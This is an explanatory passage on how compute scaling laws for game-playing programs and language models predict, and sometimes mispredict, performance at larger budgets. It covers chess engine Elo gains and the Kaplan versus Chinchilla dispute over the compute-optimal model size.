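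The 200-fold increase in compute is also doubtful. Each of hippke's games ran on a single processor core at 1.5 million nodes a second, with about 2.1 seconds per move. That is about 3 million nodes per move, not the 17.5 million hippke gives. The increase would then be about 35-fold, and Rebel's gain would be about 53 points per doubling.

The figure of 90,000 nodes for the Pentium may also be wrong. At the speed hippke lists for a similar chip, searching that many nodes takes only about 15 seconds. If the 1996 rating came from games at the traditional tournament pace of three minutes per move, Rebel's original budget was much larger, and the increase was even smaller. A match between Rebel 6 at its old speed and Rebel 6 at its new speed would measure the gain without rating lists.

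The direct results against Stockfish 13 don't have these problems. Stockfish 13 led Rebel by 941 points at equal time and matched it with 1/800 of the compute. For the two directions to be symmetrical, Rebel would have to gain 98 points from each further doubling of compute. Houdini 3 and Stockfish 8 both gained less than that at over a million nodes per move. The asymmetry is therefore probably real, but we don't know how large it is or how much of it comes from adaptation.

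Self-play distorts ratings in another way. Stockfish 13 is 631 points ahead of Stockfish 3 in matches between Stockfish versions, but only 379 ahead on a list with many different engines. hippke also reports that eight times the compute closed 189 points of the gap for Stockfish 3, which averages 63 points per doubling. Since 32 times the compute closed the whole gap, the last two doublings must have closed the remaining 190 points on the mixed list or 442 on the self-play scale, which is 95 or 221 per doubling. Gains normally shrink as compute grows, so neither figure fits well, but the one from the mixed list is much closer. The Belle, Fritz and Houdini figures also come from self-play and probably overstate what extra compute is worth against other opponents.

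Stockfish's developers have since made a much cleaner comparison, with about 70,000 games in each match. In games of ten seconds per player, Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as much time as Stockfish 17 to play on equal terms. In one-minute games it needed an estimated 16 times as much. This factor had to be estimated because Stockfish 17 was still ahead when Stockfish 14 had eight times as much time, the largest handicap tested. With equal time and openings that favour one side, which make draws rarer, Stockfish 17 led by 165 Elo points in the faster games and 164 in the slower ones. The compute-equivalent gain more than doubled while the Elo lead barely changed, as would happen if both engines' Elo ratings rose with compute along parallel curves that flatten out.

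### Why do the gains shrink?

Some reports of flattening may come from the way people draw the graph. If an engine gains the same number of points from every doubling of compute, its curve is logarithmic, and on a graph with a linear compute axis its progress seems to have nearly stopped. The choice of axis can't explain Houdini 3's flattening, because the table lists gains per doubling, which would be the same in every row if the curve were logarithmic. Houdini 3 still gained 78 points from the twelfth doubling, though, so its curve had not reached a plateau. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* reports over 110,000 games in which the gains shrink until the curve is almost flat, but only a few hundred were played at the highest setting, 256 million nodes.

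The limits of chess explain some of the decline. An engine that already plays almost perfectly can't gain much from more time, as a contributor to *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* points out. Two strong engines also draw most of their games from a balanced starting position, which brings their scores closer together. In *Doubling of time control*, one contributor argues that the shrinking gains show a flaw in the Elo model, since an engine clearly finds better moves with an hour to think than with a second.

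If we count only wins and losses in the Houdini games, the side with twice the nodes won 11 games for each loss in the first match and about 4 in the last. Those ratios equal leads of 416 and 247 points, a fall of about 40%. With draws included, the lead fell by about 75%. Draws therefore account for a good part of the decline but not all of it, since doubling the compute was worth less at higher speeds even in decisive games.

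We don't know how far these engines are from the ceiling, the rating that perfect play would reach. Laskos fitted a formula to the Houdini gains and added them up over endless further doublings, which put the ceiling at about 4870, some 1,700 points above Houdini's rating in slow games. Another forum member did the same with a simpler rule of thumb that Laskos gave for the same data, and got a ceiling about 300 points lower.

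Rebel 6 probably gained so little because of its design. An engine with an older evaluation function and less selective search spends much of its extra compute on lines that don't matter. A ceiling can't explain the small gain, because Rebel was playing at about 2700 and Stockfish 13 beat it almost every time with the same compute. Stockfish 8, at about the same level of strength, gained 277 points when its compute doubled from 17,000 to 34,000 nodes per move. Even if hippke's 200-fold figure for Rebel is several times too high, Rebel needed far more than a doubling for a similar gain, unless the games behind its old rating were played at tournament pace.

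At around four million nodes per move, Houdini 3 and Stockfish 8 probably both played at between 3200 and 3300 Elo. Doubling from about two million nodes to four million gained Houdini 79 points but Stockfish only 28. If a ceiling on chess strength were the only cause of diminishing returns, two equally strong engines should gain about the same from a doubling. However, the Stockfish figure comes from 100 games, so the difference could be chance.

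### Testing every change at two speeds

Stockfish also usually gains less from extra speed in slow games than in fast ones. For small speedups, its developers found that each 1% added about 2.1 Elo points with ten seconds per player and 1.4 with a minute. A 16% speedup added 32 points at the fast setting and 21 at the slow one. An 8% speedup added 14 and 12 points, but each figure had an uncertainty of about three points, so the difference between them isn't clear.

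Improvements to the software also look smaller in slow games. Between Stockfish 9 in 2018 and Stockfish 18 in January 2026, the engine's rating rose by 470 points in short games, 338 in long ones and 268 in very long ones, according to the Computer Chess Index (2026). Slow games end in draws more often, which explains at least some of the difference. A contributor to *Stockfish testing at STC and LTC* says strong engines typically draw 40% of games at a fast rating-list speed and about 60% at one ten times slower, and considers it normal for a gain of 4 points to shrink to 2.

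Stockfish's developers mostly have to test in fast games, because a single change can need tens of thousands of them. They normally test each change twice, to avoid settings that work only at high speed. When Ed Schröder, who wrote the engine Rebel, asked about this in his thread *Stockfish scaling*, the developers told him that a change had to pass a test with 15 seconds per game and then one with 60. They said they had often seen changes pass the first test and fail the second. Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, which gives instructions for its public testing system, still calls for both a short and a long test.

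A second test helps only if its games are long enough, and even a minute per game is much faster than a serious competition. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20220217-1945* (2022) records that in February 2022 the developers adopted search settings they had tuned over 150,000 games at a very long time control, although the settings had done badly in the short test. Under the usual order of tests, the developers would have rejected them at the first step.

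The opposite happened in May 2025, when the developers removed a recently accepted change because it didn't seem to work at longer time controls. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250513-1832* (2025) lists the results of two very long tests totaling over 320,000 games. Removing the change gained about one Elo point.

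## Do learning and sampling programs for Go, Hex and other games scale more predictably?

The older Go programs, which judged positions by random sampling, gained less from each doubling of compute than from the one before, as hand-built chess engines did. Programs that learn by playing themselves have followed simple laws over much wider ranges, but those laws also break down, sometimes abruptly.

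Nobody had written a good evaluation function for Go, so from 2006 many programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which doesn't need one. To judge a position, the program plays the game out to the end many times with partly random moves and counts how often each side wins. It also builds a search tree and runs more of these playouts from the moves that have done best so far.

More playouts reduce the random error in the estimated chance of winning. In an even position, this error is typically about 5 percentage points after 100 playouts and 0.5 after 10,000. But if the playouts are systematically biased, the average converges to the wrong value. Suppose the bias makes the best move look 3 percentage points worse than another move. The best move will still come out ahead by chance about a third of the time with 100 playouts of each move, but almost never with 10,000.

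A bigger search tree can correct the bias in playouts, because it replaces random moves with look-ahead. In theory, the search eventually finds perfect play, but this can take impossibly long. *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree* describes 15 Go positions in which White is winning with two safe groups of stones. The search tree of the Go program Fuego was usually deep enough to show that one group was safe, but not that both were. Fuego therefore depended on playouts, in which blunders often killed a group. *Analyzing Simulations* (2013) hypothesizes that avoiding systematic bias in playouts matters much more than reducing their other errors.

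In *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010) give an example where more compute made their Go program, MoGo, play worse. In the position, which a beginner can solve, Black has already won a race to capture stones and should play elsewhere. MoGo chose a good move every time with 1,000 playouts, but only 58% of the time with 30,000.

Fixing the playouts is difficult. In a similar position where Black did need to play in the race, MoGo found a good move in 32% of runs, and adding a specialised solver raised that to 79%. But no version with a solver won more than half its games against the original. The solver calculated who would win the race, but didn't assess how the race affected the rest of the board.

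### Doubling the playouts

Bourki and colleagues also played MoGo against a copy of itself with twice as many playouts. The Elo gains below come from applying the expected-score formula to their results.

| Playouts doubled from | Score on 9×9 board | Elo gain | Score on 19×19 board | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
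| 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

On the full-size board, the gain at 16,000 playouts was four times the gain at 256,000. Someone could easily have assumed that the larger gain would persist, because published experiments usually used fewer playouts than programs had in real games. In Havannah, another board game, the version with the better playouts gained 95 points from 50 to 100 playouts, but only about 14 from 5,000 to 10,000. Bourki and colleagues note that self-play exaggerates such gains, as it probably does in chess.

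Fuego also gained less strength each time its thinking time doubled. A curve fitted to these gains levelled off far below perfect play, and on a 32-core competition machine Fuego was already within about 500 Elo points of that ceiling. But the search corrects its mistakes so slowly that very slow improvement may produce the same fitted curve as a real ceiling.

A program's design could matter more than its hardware. At the 2009 Computer Olympiad, Zen ran on a single four-core machine and defeated Fuego, which ran on ten eight-core machines, and MoGo, which ran on twenty 32-core machines. Programs of the time were bad at sharing a search between machines, so they wasted some of the extra hardware.

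AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, uses a neural network in place of random playouts. The network estimates who is winning and suggests moves, which a tree search then improves. The program plays itself and trains the network on the results, so it can reduce the bias in its judgements. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes an open reimplementation, reports that doubling the search still added about 200 Elo points to the final model. That is more than three times MoGo's gain at 256,000 playouts, but programs of this type usually search far fewer positions, so they may just be on a steeper part of their scaling curve.

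### Predicting large Hex boards from small ones

AlphaZero-style programs also have a compute budget for training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied how training compute affects strength in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying depth, width and length of training. The program MoHex can play perfectly on these boards, so Jones set perfect play at zero Elo and gave weaker players negative ratings.

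Each training run improved for a while and then flattened out. By taking the best result from any run at each amount of compute, Jones got a re-tuned curve, at least for network size and training length. Its sloping part follows

Elo = 510·log₁₀C − 430·n − 4400

where C is the training compute in FLOP and n is the number of cells along one side of the board. The rating can't fall below that of random play or rise above zero, so the full curve is a straight slope between two flat stretches.

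On the sloping part of the curve, ten times the compute adds about 510 rating points. Each extra row and column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by 10^(430/510), or about seven. On the 9×9 board, the formula reaches perfect play at about 1.6×10^16 FLOP. Without a ceiling there, extending the sloping line to 10^17 FLOP, Jones's limit for that board, would give a rating 400 points above perfect play.

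Jones then fitted the law to the smaller boards alone and used it to predict results on the larger ones. The predictions were accurate even though the larger boards needed orders of magnitude more compute. The prediction error fell roughly exponentially as Jones added more board sizes to the fit.

It helped that the training recipe stayed almost the same. Jones used one batch size on every board, chosen because a calculation gave about that value for the largest boards, and set each board's maximum network size from preliminary experiments. Someone forecasting results on an untried board wouldn't have this information.

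The numbers also depend on how one measures strength. When Jones rated every program by its games against a single top program, the slope rose to 600 points, and each step in board size multiplied the compute for perfect play by nearly ten instead of seven. Over five steps, the two compute estimates diverge by a factor of about five.

Jones points out that a program with twice its opponent's training compute wins roughly two thirds of the time. A toy model that Jones credits to Paul Christiano gives exactly two thirds. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with compute C₁ then beats one with C₂ with probability C₁/(C₁ + C₂), which is a gain of exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this slope as a reference for judging whether a system uses compute better or worse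 than independent sampling. The Hex programs did somewhat better than independent sampling by this measure.

Training and search can also substitute for each other. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let a program keep the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search compute, until the search was down to a single position. A developer whose program will play many games may therefore do better to train it for longer and have it search less.

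### Connect Four, Pentago and the size of AlphaZero

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) tested AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, where players rotate a quarter of the board each turn and try to line up five pieces. Neumann and Gros trained every configuration six times and left most settings at the software's defaults.

They measured playing strength as γ, where a player with strength γ₁ has an expected score of γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂) against one with strength γ₂. Elo is 400·log₁₀γ, so if Elo rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, strength is a power law in compute. With plenty of training, strength grew as N^0.88 in Connect Four and N^0.87 in Pentago, where N is the number of parameters. With the best network size for each compute budget C, strength grew as C^0.55 in both games. These laws held until the programs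 came close to perfect play.

An exponent of 0.55 means a gain of 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, less than half of Jones's figure for Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why the gain is smaller. The games differ, and Jones varied the depth of the networks, while Neumann and Gros varied only the width. Their experiments support the form of Jones's law but also show that its slope can't be applied to another game or training recipe.

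If strength grows with network size N as N^0.88, and with compute C as C^0.55 when that compute is used optimally, then the best network size grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. With ten times the compute, the best network is about four times as large.

When Neumann and Gros extended this rule to AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, both networks were far below the predicted size. If the rule applied to Go and chess, networks up to a hundred times larger would have played better for the same training compute. Whether it applies is very uncertain, because the extrapolation changes the games, the type of network and the amount of compute. The rule also ignores the compute used during play. With a fixed amount of compute per move, a larger network has to search less, and the largest Connect Four networks tested this way no longer followed the upward trend.

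Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, gave a lower exponent of 0.49. After ten tenfold increases in compute from the same starting point, the network sizes recommended under the two exponents differ by a factor of about 20. The rule fitted to Oware still implied that AlphaZero's network was too small, but by much less.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites the scaling laws for Hex, Connect Four and Pentago as examples of performance that grows as a power of compute. It adds that performance may have no upper bound in some games where nobody knows the best strategy. That is possible, but in these three games strength stopped growing at perfect play, and the researchers could recognise that limit only because they had perfect or nearly perfect players to compare with.

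### When larger networks play worse

In Oware, strength rose steadily with network size and then fell for the largest networks. Neumann and Gros at first attributed this to how the program represented the board, but they later found the same reversal in Checkers and proposed a different cause. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), they looked at how often each position occurs. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of the n-th most common position is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, with α between 0.8 and 1.0, a pattern called Zipf's law. It arises because games begin from the same position and branch out, so early positions recur often and most later ones are rare.

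According to a theory developed for language models, networks learn tasks in order of frequency, and each task takes up a fixed amount of the network's capacity. Larger networks can therefore learn rarer tasks, and loss falls as a power law as networks grow. The game programs partly fit this theory. Their accuracy was highest on the most common positions, even though these are the hardest to calculate. When Neumann and Gros made the programs choose moves less randomly during test games, both the distribution of positions and the scaling exponent changed.

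But the theory doesn't explain the size of the exponents. In the paper's version, loss falls with network size only if α is greater than 1, but the measured values of α were no higher than 1.

In Oware and Checkers, unlike the other two games, players remove pieces. As the board empties, many games converge on the same few endings, so late positions become unusually common. The larger Oware networks evaluated these endings better than the smaller networks did, but evaluated openings worse. The largest one improved on openings early in training and then got worse. The gain on endings was worth less than the loss on openings, because a search can solve most endings without much help from the network.

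This explanation fits the data but is incomplete, because removing all the late positions from training didn't solve the problem. Oware programs with other settings reached higher ratings, so the fall wasn't caused by programs reaching perfect play. A forecaster who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen a good straight line and no sign that ratings would fall for larger ones.

### Testing a forecast at a hundred times the compute

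The closest later follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, covers two single-player games: Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a game of exploration and survival. The researchers computed Elo ratings by comparing different programs' scores on the same levels. They fitted straight lines to results between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP, choosing the network size, batch size and learning rate for each budget. The slopes were 241 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute for Starpilot and 224 for Craftax.

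At ten times the largest fitted budget, the forecast was 41 points too high in Starpilot and 45 too low in Craftax. At a hundred times, it was about 80 points too high in both, and the programs scored what the law had predicted for a little less than half the compute. That forecast is useful for many purposes, but the laws were worse at predicting the gain between those two larger budgets. The configurations they recommended gained 210 points in Starpilot and only 123 in Craftax, little more than half of what the Craftax law predicted.

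Craftax also had a temporary reversal at small budgets. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, lost to it at 3×10^14 and beat it again at 10^15. The researchers think this happened because the programs first learned to fight enemies, then largely gave up fighting and switched to entering a dungeon, which earned more reward. The switch didn't require a bigger network, and the smaller one could get more practice from the same compute. Someone who compared the two networks only at the first two budgets would have concluded that smaller networks were better as compute grew.

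## Why did the first scaling law for language models give wrong advice for larger budgets?

Developers who followed the first influential scaling law for language models put most of their extra compute into bigger models and little into more text. The law was fitted to runs that all used the same training recipe, which suited small runs badly. The fit also left out some of the compute, and the missing share was largest in small runs. Both errors made the best model size appear to grow too fast with compute, so the law's advice got worse as budgets grew.

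In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues asked how best to divide a compute budget C between the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most modern language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that the best N grows as C^0.73. Since C is roughly 6ND, the best D grows as C^0.27.

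"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" fitted a formula in which one part of the loss comes from the model's limited size and another from stopping training early. The first part shrinks as the number of parameters to the power −0.077, and the second as the number of training steps to the power −0.76. Halving the second part therefore takes about 2.5 times as many steps, while halving the first takes about 8,000 times as many parameters. For this reason, the paper recommended putting most of a larger budget into size and suggested that "big models may be more important than big data."

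Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

In 2022 a DeepMind team reached a different answer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and estimated the best size in three ways. They first trained each model size for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. They then fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and located the lowest point of the resulting valley in the loss. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

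L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite data. For a fixed compute budget, loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is 0.5. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

The difference between exponents of 0.73 and 0.5 has little effect over a small extrapolation. For 10 times the compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model 5.4 times as large, and Hoffmann's rule makes it 3.2 times as large. But for 10,000 times the compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model about 830 times as large and uses only 12 times as much data, while Hoffmann's rule multiplies both by 100.

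Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule at Gopher's budget of 5.76×10^23 FLOP, about 190 times the largest of their nine fixed budgets. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

### Three errors that were largest in small runs

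*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) looked for the cause by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting one thing at a time. It analysed over 900 training runs, using 16 models with 5 to 901 million parameters and 12 compute budgets from 1.25×10^16 to 2.6×10^19 FLOP, a range similar to Kaplan's.

They started from an exponent of about 0.84, which is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted their own result. Kaplan's team found an exponent of 0.88 in their raw data, but they knew that their batches were too large for the small runs, so they applied a theoretical correction that lowered it to 0.73.

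Kaplan and colleagues' first error was to leave out the compute used by a model's last layer, which calculates a score for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens. They excluded the tables that represent tokens (the embeddings) from their parameter count because models of different depths then followed a single trend more closely. Looking up a token in a table takes almost no compute, but the last layer takes a lot. They may have left it out because it shared its parameters with the embedding table.

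Kaplan's method leaves out the last layer, which makes up most of a small model and little of a large one. It misses 94% of the parameters that take up compute in Porian's smallest model and 8% in the largest. For example, if the best model is ten times as large with 100 times the compute, the true exponent is 0.5. If the method misses 90% of the smaller model and none of the larger one, the counted size grows 100-fold instead of tenfold, and the counted compute grows 1,000-fold instead of 100-fold. The exponent then rises to two thirds, although the models haven't changed. Counting the last layer lowered Porian's exponent from 0.84 to 0.71.

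The second error was in the warmup, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. That is short for a long run, but at Porian's smallest budget even the smallest model can process only about 400 million tokens, so its training would end a quarter of the way through the warmup. At somewhat larger budgets, the best choice was a very small model, because it could get through the warmup. Once the budget was large enough to complete the warmup, the best amount of data grew slowly and nearly all further compute went into model size, which produced a steep line. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters, and the exponent fell to 0.60.

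Kaplan and colleagues tested different learning-rate schedules and found that the choice hardly affected the final result when models trained until they stopped improving. But they recommended stopping training long before that point, and the schedule did affect the results of models stopped that early.

The third error was in the optimizer settings. With Kaplan's batch size of about 524,000 tokens, the best small models were updated only a few hundred times during training. This again favoured very small models, which could process more tokens and so get more updates from the same compute. Porian and colleagues found that the best batch size was about 41,000 tokens for their smallest model, a thirteenth of Kaplan's, and 1.3 million for their largest. The best learning rate fell by a factor of more than five from the smallest model to the largest. Small batches also required changing β₂,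 a setting that controls how long the size of earlier updates affects later ones. With these settings adjusted for each model size, the exponent was 0.50.

The table gives the results on RefinedWeb, the larger of the two collections of web text in the study. Each row keeps the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row uses a constant learning rate after warmup.

| Training and counting method | Exponent for model size | Best number of tokens per parameter |
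|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's method | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup matched to model size | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each budget | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer settings matched to model size, no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The quality of the fit did not reveal the errors in Kaplan's method. In the uncorrected reproduction, a straight line explained 99.9% of the variation in the logarithm of the best model size, and the 95% confidence interval for the exponent ran from 0.82 to 0.85. The corrected data were no closer to a straight line. This kind of confidence interval accounts for random noise in the measurements, but the errors were systematic and changed smoothly with scale.

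Small runs alone weren't enough to make the forecast fail, either. When Porian and colleagues extended their corrected law to Chinchilla's budget, over 20,000 times the largest they had used, the predicted model size was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. The main doubt about this result is that they tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured Chinchilla's ratio. They estimate that perfect tuning would have moved the exponent by less than 0.032, away from Kaplan's.

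Kaplan's forecast of the loss was less affected. The poor settings raised the loss of small runs, while leaving the last layer out of the compute count made those runs appear to use less compute than they did. In Porian's reproduction, these errors nearly cancelled, perhaps by coincidence, so the original and corrected methods gave almost the same curve of loss against compute. A developer who checked only whether the loss followed the predicted curve could easily have missed that the models were the wrong size.

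### Was learning-rate decay to blame?

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues had partly attributed the overestimate of how fast models should grow to Kaplan and colleagues' learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually after warmup, which reduces the loss towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule of about 131 billion tokens for every model, and measured the losses of shorter runs partway through it. If the schedule had ended at that point, the learning rate would already have been lowered and the loss would have been better. They argued that the short runs therefore looked worse than they should have.

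Kaplan's learning rate schedule didn't match the length of each run, but this had little effect on the exponent. None of the best runs in Porian's experiments needed more than 10 billion tokens, and by then Kaplan's schedule would have lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. Giving every run its own decay schedule moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. With well-chosen optimizer settings, Porian and colleagues got 0.50 without any decay. Decay still lowers the loss, but it isn't needed to find the right balance between model size and data.

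Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation refers to the learning-rate schedule as a whole, which could include warmup. If it does include warmup, the explanation was partly right. Porian and colleagues take it to mean decay because the experiment that Hoffmann and colleagues cited as evidence varied only the decay.

Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of their own had more than 500 million. They had seen a slight curve in the relationship and wanted data from larger models. This explanation has held up better, because the last layer's share shrinks as models grow, a fixed warmup takes up less of a longer run, and the exact optimizer settings matter less. Larger experiments with the same faulty method would therefore have got closer to the right exponent.

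### The effect of counting parameters differently

Pearce and Song (2024) showed in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* that the way parameters were counted could produce most of the disagreement without any change to the training. They assumed Hoffmann's formula was correct and calculated what Kaplan and colleagues would have found if their models had followed it, using Kaplan's smaller model sizes and leaving embeddings out of the parameter count.

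For this they needed a rule that converts the number of parameters without embeddings, n, into the total number. From the list of Hoffmann's models, they estimated that the total is about n + 47,500·n^(1/3), where the second term is the number of embedding parameters. Embeddings therefore make up about half of the model when n is 10 million, but only about 1% when n is 10 billion.

Under this conversion, the best model size no longer follows a power law in compute. The local exponent (the slope of the curve at one point on logarithmic axes) is about 0.76 for the smallest models, rises to roughly 0.85 when embeddings make up half of the model, then falls towards 0.51 as models grow. A straight line fitted to the sizes that Kaplan studied averages over the steep part of the curve. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models in that range and got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published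 version of Hoffmann's formula they used.

They also trained five tiny models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. For the same models, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Matching the decay schedule to the length of each run raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, although it should have fallen if Hoffmann's explanation were right.

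Both investigations find that miscounting the last layer's compute contributed to Kaplan's error, but they disagree about how much. Pearce and Song can explain the shift from an exponent of 0.5 to about Kaplan's 0.73 with only the miscount and the small scale. Porian and colleagues get nearly the same exponent, 0.72, when they tune the optimizer settings but keep both the miscount and the long warmup. They object that Pearce and Song missed the warmup problem and so never explained Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88. Pearce and Song's experiments also used about a thousand times less compute. But Kaplan's smallest models were much smaller than Porian's, and the miscount is worst in tiny models, so it may have affected Kaplan's original line more than Porian's reproduction.

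Kaplan's law for the loss also left out the irreducible loss. Its exponent for compute was 0.057, while Hoffmann's formula gives an exponent of about 0.178 for the loss above the irreducible level. Pearce and Song attribute the difference to this omission, Kaplan's small models, and Kaplan's way of counting parameters.

### The contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues noticed

Kaplan and colleagues saw that their laws couldn't all hold at much larger budgets. One law gave the lowest loss that a model can reach with an amount of text D, which falls as D^(−0.095). Under their rule for dividing a compute budget C, D grows only as about C^0.26, so this limit falls as roughly C^(−0.03), or about 7% for each tenfold increase in compute. But their law for compute had the loss falling as C^(−0.05), or 11% for each tenfold increase, so the predicted loss must eventually drop below the limit.

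"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimated that the two lines cross at about 8.6×10^23 FLOP, with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The paper concluded that its laws must break down at or before that point, which it described as many orders of magnitude away. Gopher used two thirds of that much compute in 2021, the year after the paper came out.

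Kaplan and colleagues also speculated that the lines cross where transformers have learned everything that can reliably be learned from text, in which case the loss there, about 1.7, would be an estimate of the irreducible loss. Hoffmann's results point to a simpler explanation, that the amount of data was growing too slowly. In the same passage, Kaplan and colleagues calculate that data should grow as C^0.54 to keep overfitting under control, which is twice the exponent they recommend and close to what Hoffmann and colleagues later found.

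The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) remarks on a related tension between Kaplan's advice to favour parameters and Kaplan's separate laws, in which loss falls faster with more data than with more parameters. The advice and the laws are compatible because each law describes how loss changes when only one of the two inputs is scarce, while the advice is about dividing a fixed amount of compute between them.

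### Why the mistake was hard to see at small budgets

The two rules recommend nearly the same model size towards the upper end of the range that Kaplan studied. At 10^19 FLOP, both give roughly 250 million parameters. Kaplan's errors distorted large runs least, so the fitted line came closest to the right sizes there. The loss also changes slowly near the best size, so a model that is somewhat too large or too small does almost as well, as Kaplan and colleagues noted.

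*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assumes that Hoffmann's formula is correct and calculates, for other budgets, the compute-equivalent gain from sizing models by Hoffmann's rule instead of Kaplan's. The paper puts this gain at 3.7 for typical 2023 budgets. The other values here come from the paper's formula.

| Compute with Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain from Hoffmann's rule |
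|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6 |
| 10^17 | 1.5 |
| 10^18 | 1.1 |
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^21 | 1.9 |
| 1.3×10^22 (typical in 2023) | 3.7 |
| 5.76×10^23 (Gopher) | 14 |

The gain shrinks to almost nothing at around 10^19 FLOP and then grows, eventually roughly in proportion to the square root of the compute. Someone who compared the rules at 10^17, 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP would have seen the gain disappear and might have concluded that the choice of rule didn't matter for large models. The change of rule is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, as some changes of architecture are.

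The values at the smallest budgets are less reliable because they come from applying Hoffmann's formula to models much smaller than those it was fitted to. The figure for Gopher's budget also doesn't measure how much compute DeepMind wasted, because in the paper's version of Kaplan's rule, the best model for that budget has about 800 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as Gopher. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows which rule many developers were following.

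### Errors in the Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann's formula also contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat Hoffmann's third method, which fits a formula to all the runs. They didn't have the original measurements, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of Hoffmann's graphs. Their fit differed from the published one mainly in the irreducible loss and the data term.

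| | Irreducible loss E | Size term | Data term | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406/N^0.339 | 411/D^0.285 | 0.45 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482/N^0.348 | 2,085/D^0.366 | 0.51 |

At Chinchilla's scale, the original formula implies about 70 training tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues used 20, which is in line with their other two methods and with the refitted formula. The advice that developers took from the paper was therefore sound, despite the error in its printed formula.

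Besiroglu and colleagues also doubted the narrow interval that Hoffmann and colleagues had given for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. They calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but the original team probably had fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues' own 80% interval was about 50 times as wide.

Hoffmann's team later confirmed that the cause was their fitting program, which had stopped too early. The program adjusted the constants step by step to reduce the error and stopped when the improvements became very small. The team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look small. To estimate the uncertainty, they refitted the formula to many random samples of the data. Those fits also stopped early, close to where they had started, so they all gave nearly the same answer.

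Rounding made the problem worse. The paper printed the data exponent as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which raises the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

Besiroglu and colleagues list other work that used the faulty constants: studies of how to balance the costs of training and running a model, a well-known essay about running out of training data, and several of Epoch AI's own analyses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also used the rounded constants to compare the two rules. Repeating its calculation with the refitted constants lowers the gain from 3.7 to about 2.3 at 2023 budgets, and from 14 to about 6.5 at Gopher's budget. The two rules are still closest to each other at around 10^19 FLOP.

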